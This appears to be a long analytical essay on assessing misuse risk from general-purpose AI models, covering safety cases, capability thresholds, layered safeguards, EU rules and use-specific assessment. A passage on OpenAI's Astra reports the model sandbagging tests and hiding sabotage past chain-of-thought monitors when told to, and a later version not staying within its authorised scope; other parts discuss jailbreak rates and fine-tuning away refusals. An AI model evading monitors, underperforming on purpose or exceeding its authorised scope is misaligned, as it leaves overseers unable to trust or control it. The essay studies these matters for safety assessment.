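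An assessor can avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model of a given year, as well as with the latest rival. If developers had agreed that the harm should not rise more than 20 per cent above the reference, the fourth release would exceed the limit, since 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. The fourth developer might reasonably complain that other companies had caused most of the increase. But each developer can make the same complaint, and accepting it every time would leave no limit on the total increase.

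A fixed reference becomes less useful as defences and criminal methods change, so the assessor has to re-estimate the reference model's risk under current conditions.

### How caution compounds

Assessors who are unsure about a factor often choose a cautious value, such as its 95th percentile, which the true value has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If they do this for every factor and multiply the values, the product is much more cautious than any single value.

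Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors, and each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of each logarithm. The 95th percentile of one factor is 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale, so the product of all five 95th percentiles is 5 × 1.645σ above the median of the product. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √5 × σ. The cautious figure is therefore

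(5 × 1.645σ) ÷ (√5 × σ) = 3.68

standard deviations above the median, and the true value exceeds it about once in 8,500 cases. An assessor who thought the figure had a 1 in 20 chance of being too low would be badly mistaken.

The next table assumes that each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median.

| Number of factors | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile of the product | How often the truth exceeds the product of the percentiles |
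|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the median | 3 times the median | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 9 times | 4.7 times | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 27 times | 6.7 times | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 243 times | 11.7 times | 1 in 8,500 |

Factors are rarely fully independent. An expert who overestimates criminals' skill may also overestimate their number and the damage they do. If the logarithms of every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the true value would exceed the cautious figure in about one case in 60. Monte Carlo simulation can account for such correlations. Murray and colleagues drew all the values in each run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stayed together.

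The product of the 95th percentiles is useful when it is low. If the product for a gang's attacks is 5 hospital-days a year and the developer could accept 50, the assessor doesn't need a better estimate. If it is 500, the assessor has learned very little, because the true 95th percentile might be 25, which is still within the developer's limit.

It also misleads when an assessor compares two misuses. In the table, a misuse with five factors gets a figure nine times as far above its median as a misuse with three, only because somebody analysed it in more detail. The assessor may also have already been cautious when setting the envelope, for example by giving the gang a generous budget and assuming the safeguards are absent. It is usually better to estimate a full range for each factor, combine the ranges, and take a cautious percentile of the result.

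Even a very cautious figure can be too low if the assessor has left out a way of causing harm or misjudged the ranges. Murray and colleagues think the damage from a cyberattack probably has a fat tail, meaning extreme losses are more common than in a bell curve, and experts find such losses hard to estimate.

Arguments that a model is safe have the opposite problem. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in an overall claim requires extremely high confidence in each supporting claim. If a safety argument depends on five independent claims and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

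### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Some critics think that probabilities like Righetti's are too poorly grounded to use. An aviation regulator can require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours because engineers have long records of how parts fail. No such record exists for epidemics started by terrorists. Thirty years without one would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the yearly chance was below about 9.5 per cent.

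Righetti acknowledges much of this, noting that people are bad at telling a one-in-100-year event from a one-in-1,000-year event, and that experts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even with similar risk models. The public record of attempts is also incomplete. For one poison, some specialists believed that the true rate in the United States was more than thirty times the official one. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts said uncertain biological data and the unwritten skills involved in laboratory work made it harder to set credible baselines. Once someone publishes an estimate of "1 per cent a year", others may quote it without its range of 0.15 to 13 per cent.

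Supporters of numerical estimates reply that a developer who releases or withholds a model is acting on some view of the probability anyway. Writing the number down lets other people see which factor they disagree about and check the prediction. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the yearly figures show no change, somebody can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

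This reply is stronger for cyberattacks, which cause losses every year, than for epidemics, where the evidence would come too late. Agreement between forecasters is a poor substitute for checking estimates against events. Righetti's reviewers gave estimates close to his, but they were reviewing his analysis, and Murray and colleagues warn that showing experts a finished set of estimates may bias their own estimates towards it.

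Whether the estimates are good enough also depends on the decision. Righetti treats $100 billion as the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety policy, and he values the 12,000 deaths a year that his hypothetical AI would add at about that amount. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 added deaths, or about $50 billion at the same rate. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the AI would reach the $100 billion threshold. They are more useful for answering a developer who thinks such attacks are too rare to need safeguards, because even the low ends of the two ranges with the AI available are 1,200 and 550 expected deaths a year.

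## Deciding on release and safeguards

Anyone deciding whether to release a model has an estimate of harm with a very wide range, and needs an argument for going ahead despite that uncertainty. Engineers in dangerous industries call a written argument of this kind a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes its definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard, which requires evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A general-purpose model has no given application, so its safety case has to cover the whole envelope of uses the release allows. A safety case for a hosted service with usage caps therefore doesn't cover the same model with its weights published.

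Google DeepMind describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the *inability argument*, the developer claims that the model cannot give dangerous help, or cannot give it well enough to matter. In the *safeguards argument*, the developer accepts that the model could give such help but claims that safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable.

### The inability argument

| Premise | Evidence that would defeat it |
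|---|---|
| The assessor knows which abilities a misuser would need from the model | A route to the same harm that needs different abilities |
| The proxy tasks require those abilities and are no harder than the real steps | A model that fails the tests but helps with the real work |
| The assessor tried as hard as the misuser would | A new prompting method, tool or training run that raises the score well above the assessor's |
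| The score is far enough below the dangerous level | Scores that rise fast enough to reach that level before the next test |

If one premise fails, the developer can no longer rely on the argument, although the model may still turn out to be harmless.

The third premise can fail after release without any change to the model. Google DeepMind cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Once they published this result, a developer could no longer have based its argument on the old scores.

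### The safeguards argument

| Premise | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The developer can tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones | Harmful help that a misuser assembled from innocent-looking requests |
| The safeguards stop a determined misuser often enough | A jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals) that works reliably |
| Misusers cannot go round the safeguards | Stolen weights, or a customer who fine-tunes the refusals away |
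| The developer will notice failures and repair them in time | Abuse that went on for months before anyone noticed |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | An estimate of harm, using the measured failure rate, that exceeds the developer's limit |

Developers test the second premise by red-teaming the safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in far more effort than the testers. It also recommends keeping the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the testers are less likely to share the builders' blind spots.

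Most developers use several layers of safeguards. Suppose that each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten. One request in a thousand (0.1³) gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in ten does if the same trick defeats them all. Google DeepMind expects different methods to fail in "somewhat decorrelated" ways, which would put the true figure between the two. The red team therefore has to attack the layers together, because the combined failure rate can't be calculated from the separate ones.

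The last premise has the least support. Google DeepMind says red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but concedes that more research is needed to connect this difficulty to overall risk. For example, a developer may know that its testers needed 200 hours to find a jailbreak, but not how many gangs would spend that long looking for one.

### Why safeguards are weak for open weights

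A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of what the safeguards argument relies on.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works until a misuser finds a jailbreak | A misuser can remove it by fine-tuning |
| Suppressing the dangerous ability | Makes the ability harder to reach | Works only if restoring the ability is expensive |
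| Filters and monitoring | The developer can block a request or pass it to a weaker model | The developer sees no requests |
| Vetting users | The developer can reserve risky abilities for customers it has checked | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Repairs after release | The developer can retrain the model or close accounts | Old copies go on working as before |
| Keeping the weights secret | Stops misusers from going round the other safeguards | Impossible |

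Suppression is the only safeguard in the table that might still work after a model's weights are published. Ideally, according to Google DeepMind, restoring a suppressed ability would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Researchers disagree about whether any existing method really removes knowledge from a model's weights.

An open-weight developer therefore has to rely mainly on the inability argument, supported by tests on a version without working safeguards, or on a claim that the model adds little marginal risk. The developer can also help strengthen defences elsewhere. If software companies use a model to find and repair their own flaws before its release, those repairs still protect people after the weights are public. This approach is more promising against hacking than against biological weapons, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't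 be repaired like software flaws.

### Thresholds and margins

A developer needs to know when the inability argument will no longer hold. Google DeepMind defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold needs safeguards.

Tests happen only now and then, and safeguards take time to build, so the alarm has to go off below the threshold. Suppose that the dangerous level corresponds to 60 per cent on a hacking test. The scores of successive versions rise by 4 points a month, the developer tests every two months, new safeguards take three months, and weak elicitation might understate the score by 5 points. The alarm should then go off at

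60 − 4 × (2 + 3) − 5 = 35 per cent.

If progress doubled to 8 points a month, the alarm would have to go off at 15 per cent. Google DeepMind reports that developers set such buffers in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods. A buffer based on last year's pace may be much too small, especially if the developer's own models are speeding up its research.

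Even with a buffer, the results may be ambiguous. As a precaution, the developer can then treat the model as though it had reached the threshold until better evidence arrives. Doing so unnecessarily causes some delay and blocks some customers, but failing to do so when the model is dangerous could put it on the market without adequate safeguards.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, one step above High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the decision to an internal evaluation that found significant advances in hacking and in programming by AI agents.

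A model is Critical under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of it as an agent. These measures mattered before release because someone could have stolen the weights, and an agent can do damage by itself during testing.

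On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In separate expert-led trials, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

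This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it does not neatly match the definition. The announcement describes attacks on a few kinds of software, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". If OpenAI stretched the definition, it erred toward caution.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By then OpenAI could not use the inability argument, so the release depended on safeguards. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that looked risky got a model that refused a wider range of requests.

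In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, nearly a fivefold improvement. For somebody who keeps trying, the improvement is smaller. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in eight would be

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51 per cent,

against over 98 per cent for the older model. Real attempts are not independent, and these figures cover only the model's own refusals. They do suggest how much depends on the filters, and on closing an account before the eighth attempt.

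OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a weakness in its monitoring. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which it asked for evasion. That is more reassuring about what the model would do unprompted than about misuse, since a misuser could try giving the same instruction.

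Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A misuse assessment could easily have missed this problem, because it lay in the model's own behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release, with misuse by customers mainly a concern at the last stage.

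### Claude Opus 5.5: one threshold reached, another not

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. For this release, Anthropic therefore uses the safeguards argument for known weapons and the inability argument for new ones.

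The CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 rests largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, had reached its own CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". The finding for Opus 5.5 is subject to the same uncertainty, plus any added by the differences between the models. Over a chain of such comparisons, small differences can add up, just as small increases in marginal risk can, unless somebody assesses a model directly against the threshold.

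MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, posted on the forum LessWrong, found that most of the decision depended on exercises in which people judged the model's strategy, ideas and technical advice. Other researchers cannot easily repeat such exercises, but it is hard to see how an automated test could measure whether a model replaces a world-class specialist. The better remedy is probably to have a second group of experts judge the same work.

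To limit the use of Opus 5.5 for hacking, Anthropic relied heavily on safeguards outside the model. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Google DeepMind lists switching to a weaker model as a possible response to misuse, provided that the weaker model cannot itself cause large-scale harm.

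Anthropic also set its filters to leave a "wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, so the filters block some harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million cybersecurity requests are malicious.

| Filter setting | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margin | 95 | 20,000 |
| Wider margin | 99 | 50,000 |

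The wider margin stops four more malicious requests and blocks 30,000 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the four would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but many of the 30,000 would come from people trying to protect hospitals. Vetting users reduces the number of legitimate requests blocked. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic offers the version with stricter safeguards to everyone and the more permissive one to people and organisations it has checked.

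Anthropic again assumed that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

### Thresholds that outsiders cannot check

A threshold constrains a developer only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. In its review of gpt-oss, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. o3 had reached the expert level on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether passing that test too would have led to a High classification.

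OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning that it had written down in advance which results would count. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

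There are fair reasons to use judgement rather than a mechanical rule. Such a rule would have counted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, although OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the answers. Models also eventually score near the maximum on a test, so a rule written for last year's tests may soon classify every new model as dangerous.

A developer that has spent heavily on a model has an obvious reason to interpret a doubtful result in its favour, and nobody can check whether it did if the threshold is unpublished. Mentioning "available safeguards" in a decision about capability is also odd. If good safeguards can keep a model below High, the label mixes two arguments for release, low capability and good safeguards, and it becomes misleading once somebody removes the safeguards.

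METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests developers could update the thresholds regularly, as long as the public or outside reviewers see the new ones before any test that uses them. A developer could still use judgement, but only to make a classification stricter.

Published wording can change too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to its policy. The old threshold seems easier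 to meet. In June, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged it below CB-2. OpenAI was also revising its rules while it assessed a model against them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, between the two Astra announcements, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

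Outsiders may soon see more of OpenAI's safety work. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first groups to work inside the company, where they are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. It is unclear whether they will also see the thresholds.

### The European rules

The European Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. For each of the four risks the Code names, the developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. The developer may add other measures, such as estimates of harm. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable.

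The developer must leave a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its capabilities, and misusers may defeat the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It has to strengthen the safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and assess the risk again.

The Code does not set the acceptable level of risk, so two developers could set different tiers for the same risk and both comply if both can justify them. The developer reports its tiers and reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but publishes only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. A regulator would therefore be better able to answer METR's complaint than someone relying on the public record.

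Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

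The Commission does not license models before release, so it will often act after a model is in use. A recall can still work for a hosted model, but it would not delete the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

### When to assess again

A decision to release a model remains justified only while the assumptions behind it hold. Under the Code, a developer must update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. If the developer plans a change that would undermine the justification, it must finish the new assessment before making the change. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related rule under which Anthropic must discuss how a significantly more capable new model affects the last risk report.

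The following changes call for a new assessment:

- *New tools or more computing.* Either may let a model pass a test that it failed before.
- *Wider access.* Safeguards that were adequate for a few hundred vetted testers may not be adequate for the public.
- *Fine-tuning by customers.* Google DeepMind warns that even training data that looks harmless can remove a model's refusals.
- *Published or stolen weights.* Most of the safeguards argument then fails.
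- *Looser safeguards.* Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. The model could do no more than before, but its users could get more from it.
- *A better method of elicitation, or a reliable jailbreak.* Either can defeat the original argument without any action by the developer.
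- *A fault in a test.* Contamination or a mistake in a simulated network may mean that the original score was wrong.
- *Evidence of misuse.* This includes near misses, and incidents with similar models from other companies.
- *Changes in the outside world.* Criminals may find a way round a step that used to stop them, such as getting bank accounts for stolen payments.

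## What an assessment of a particular use adds

After a developer releases a model, other organisations build it into their products. Suppose a city's benefits office uses one to read housing support claims and advise clerks which to refuse. Another company lets anyone chat with the same model on a public web page without logging in. The developer's assessment may show what an extortion gang could do with the model, but the benefits office can't learn from it how many tenants would wrongly lose their rent money.

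Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can properly assess the risk of a general-purpose model without first specifying where people will use it.

### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes this view from safety engineering. She wrote the paper for the security firm Trail of Bits and posted it on a preprint server in 2026. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

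1. *A system can be unsafe even when it does what its makers want.* A self-driving car may need to move into the correct lane before a turn, which is an ordinary requirement of the system. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross the lane boundary if another road user would have to speed up, slow down or swerve too sharply. In the same way, a developer who shows that a model follows its makers' values has not yet shown that it is safe.
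2. *Risk depends on operating conditions.* The likelihood of a hazard and its severity both change with the setting.
3. *A general-purpose model has no defined operating conditions.* It has so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that Khlaaf calls the evaluation of its safety "intractable".
4. *Each intended use therefore needs its own assessment.* Even if two uses share a risk, its source and consequences may differ.

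Khlaaf is right that nobody can calculate the total. If each use *i* carries a risk *rᵢ*, then

total risk = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

and an assessor who can't list the uses can't add them up. But the total can't be smaller than any one of its parts, so a single dangerous use is enough to show that the total is high. A worst-case assessment relies on this. It can find a serious danger without a complete list of uses, but it can't show that the uses missing from the list are harmless.

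### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving cars begin by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. Once engineers have written down the conditions, they know which situations to test, and operators can tell when the car is outside the domain.

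Khlaaf adapts the idea to AI by replacing roads and weather with five categories. The last two columns apply these categories to the invented benefits office and chat service.

| Category | Benefits office | Anonymous chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Government; claims for housing support | Whatever users bring |
| Users and agents | Forty clerks who use the model, and claimants whom it affects | Anyone, including children and criminals |
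| Vector (the part of the system where a problem can enter or spread) | Claim forms, uploaded documents and the clerk's screen | The chat box |
| Protected characteristics | Disability, language, migration status and others | Unknown, since the company doesn't ask |
| Assets | Benefit money and claimants' records | The company's computers |

Assessors go through the combinations of these categories and look for hazards in each. Khlaaf lists 17 domains, 8 main kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. Even without the vectors, that makes 17 × 8 × 19 × 7 = 18,088 combinations. Fixing the domain reduces the number to 1,064. The office can dismiss most of those quickly because it knows its clerks, forms and claimants, but the chat company can dismiss very few of the full 18,088.

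For each hazard, the assessor records what would trigger it and what could follow, then rates its severity from 1 to 4 and its likelihood from A to E. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups, so it may mistake a cancer on darker skin for something benign. She rates this 2B, meaning critical and probable. The developer then adds a safeguard, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until no unacceptable risk remains. Khlaaf leaves open how to determine the likelihood, so that rating is a judgement, like the probabilities in estimates of misuse.

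*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) describes a quicker way for an organisation to sort its uses, based on how independently the model acts and how severe the effects of a mistake would be. A tool that summarises documents counts as low risk, while one that drafts technical requirements needs explicit checks before anyone deploys it. The benefits office could likewise require stricter checks for a model that refuses claims than for one that summarises them.

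Khlaaf compares her approach with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every kind of travel, so she sees no reason why assessors should first have to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. The comparison is a good argument for stating the conditions before the assessment begins, but a weaker one for assessing each use separately. One certified design can serve many airlines on many routes, so a type certificate is closer to an assessment of a model within stated limits than to an assessment of a single use.

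### Context that the model never sees

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the misuser can leave out whatever makes the request harmful.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is urgent and ask them to open a link. Many legitimate emails do the same. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the misuser doesn't have to show the model. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

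If honest and criminal requests look identical to the model, any rule it follows will refuse the same share of both. Suppose criminals make 200 out of a million requests for business emails. A rule that refused 90 per cent of the criminal requests would refuse 180 of them, along with about 900,000 honest ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Willison (2026) relays a similar complaint about software security. Defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the repair, and removing that ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

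Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which gives much more evidence than a single request.

Suppose one account in 5,000 belongs to a criminal, and each of a criminal's requests looks slightly suspicious, raising the odds by a factor of 1.05. After *n* independent requests,

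odds that the account is criminal = (1 ÷ 5,000) × 1.05ⁿ.

One request hardly changes the odds that an account is criminal, but after 200 requests they are about 3.5 to 1 in favour. The method works less well than the formula suggests, because real requests are not independent and because a gang could spread the same requests over 20 accounts, which would leave the odds for each at about 1 in 3,070.

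Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally included sexual images made of people without their consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person shown had consented. They still think it's reasonable for a developer to have its model refuse all nude images, because society loses much less than it would if models refused to write emails.

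Their argument is mainly about refusals, and much less about finding out what a model can do. They think red-teaming can't settle whether a model could be misused, since any model could be, but they want testers to build strong attacks so that defenders get early warning. They would rather outsiders did this, because a developer that found a danger it couldn't fix would have to admit to it. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous shows that a developer will sometimes do such work, at least before release.

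The phishing example also depends on the model doing only one part of the attack. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the web page and collects the passwords has much more information about the attack, so the misuser has to lie as well as leave things out, as the espionage group did with Claude. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that developers verify facts about the user, such as membership of an institution, because a misuser can easily invent context inside a request. This could help a hospital's security team get answers that a stranger would not, but it wouldn't help a chat service that lets everyone stay anonymous.

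### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to put a safety measure in the model itself. Other measures belong in the system around the model or in the place where people use it, and choosing between them takes skill. He thought Narayanan and Kapoor had made several important points but objected to blanket statements that rule out any of these options.

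The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor think training a model to refuse has some use, and O'Keefe thinks other measures are needed too. They still disagree about how often a measure inside the model is worthwhile. That depends on whether the harm can be recognised from the request or the output, and on how much legitimate work the measure would prevent.

A measure inside the model applies in every product that uses the model unchanged, including products whose makers have added no safeguards. The phishing example does not show this advantage. If a developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data, for instance, the benefits office and the chat company both get a model with less of that knowledge without having to do anything.

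*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, gives O'Keefe some support. It sorts controls into three layers: the training data, changes to the trained model, and checks on inputs, outputs and actions after deployment. Each layer tends to fail in its own ways when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. It also concedes that much knowledge has both good and bad uses, the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

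### When the user is hostile

An operational design domain works for people who intend to stay within it. The benefits office can decide that only its clerks will use the model, and its technical staff can enforce that. A gang with a downloaded copy declares no domain and has no reason to stay within one, so assessments of declared uses alone would miss the gang's misuse.

Some harms are so severe that they should be assessed before anyone names an application. If a model could help a small group start an epidemic, people might not learn of that use until the epidemic had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the hard parts of such an attack, such as getting materials and keeping cells alive in a laboratory, are outside the model. The null result of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices gives this some support. But researchers got that result by testing models against a possible misuse,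 before the question had come up in any real application.

Khlaaf's framework can include such work, although she designed it mainly for other harms. She defines safety as protecting the world from a system, and security as protecting the system from hostile people. Misuse fits neither definition neatly, because the gang uses the model to attack somebody else. She suggests treating a threat as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment. An assessor could do this by adding hostile users to the "users and agents" category, even when the deployer does not intend to serve them.

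Tests of the model alone have the opposite weakness, because they leave out victims, institutions and defences. The fraud gang in the earlier example had enough bank accounts to receive only 40 payments a month. If better checks by banks cut that to ten, the gang's frauds would fall by three quarters, but the model's score for writing letters would stay the same.

*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) proposes a two-stage assessment for this reason. Testers first use benchmarks and red-teaming to find out how severe a model's problems are, without knowing the application. They then test the specific application with its real users, data and procedures, and estimate the risk only after that. This order works well for assessing misuse because the general tests can begin before customers or criminals have the model.

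### Rules for uses and rules for models

Legislators face the same choice as assessors. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that legislators should normally regulate what people do with AI and what happens as a result, because a single model may write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants. Each of these uses raises different concerns and involves different laws and experts.

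Part of their case is that a particular use is easier to test. The developer of a tenant-screening tool can set aside past cases with known outcomes and count how many the tool gets wrong. The test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and others can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single target, so testers measure broad abilities, which are often only weakly linked to performance on a real task.

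Wang and colleagues also think rules about models tend to rely on whatever is easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training. A computing threshold can miss a small model used to spread misinformation and catch a large one used to simulate the climate. It can also change what developers build. When European law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, methods that may be at least as risky.

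They accept rules about the technology itself under three conditions:

- Regulating the use would be impossible or impractical.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

Catastrophic misuse is their leading example of a harm for which ordinary rules may come too late, and they compare it with nuclear accidents. This exception covers much of what a worst-case assessment looks for. Applying it also depends on such assessments, because a legislator can't show that a model would plausibly contribute to a biological attack without evidence about what the model can do. Wang and colleagues criticise a vetoed Californian bill, SB 1047, for requiring developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm. They object that testing the model alone ignores how people would use it. Developers can address this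 by stating their assumptions about users, and it is a poor reason to skip the test for the most severe harms.

Wang and colleagues propose that regulators study the whole "risk chain", the steps from a harmful intention to the harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from an idea through genetic data to a living organism and its release. At each step, the regulator identifies what makes progress difficult, which laws rely on that difficulty, and whether AI could remove it. For example, a law that controls dangerous materials would be less effective if a model could suggest substitutes that anyone can buy. An assessor of misuse also divides a crime into steps, but mainly to decide what to test, whereas the regulator is looking for the best place to intervene, which may be a laboratory supplier rather than the AI developer.

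### Fairness depends on who is affected

Fairness is the clearest example of a problem that has to be assessed for a particular use. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, start from the broad agreement among researchers that fairness depends on context. They distinguish between the model, the system around it, and society. A speech recognition model may make more mistakes with some dialects than others. In a courtroom, those mistakes could enter the official transcript and affect a judgment. Over time, such errors could reduce one group's access to justice.

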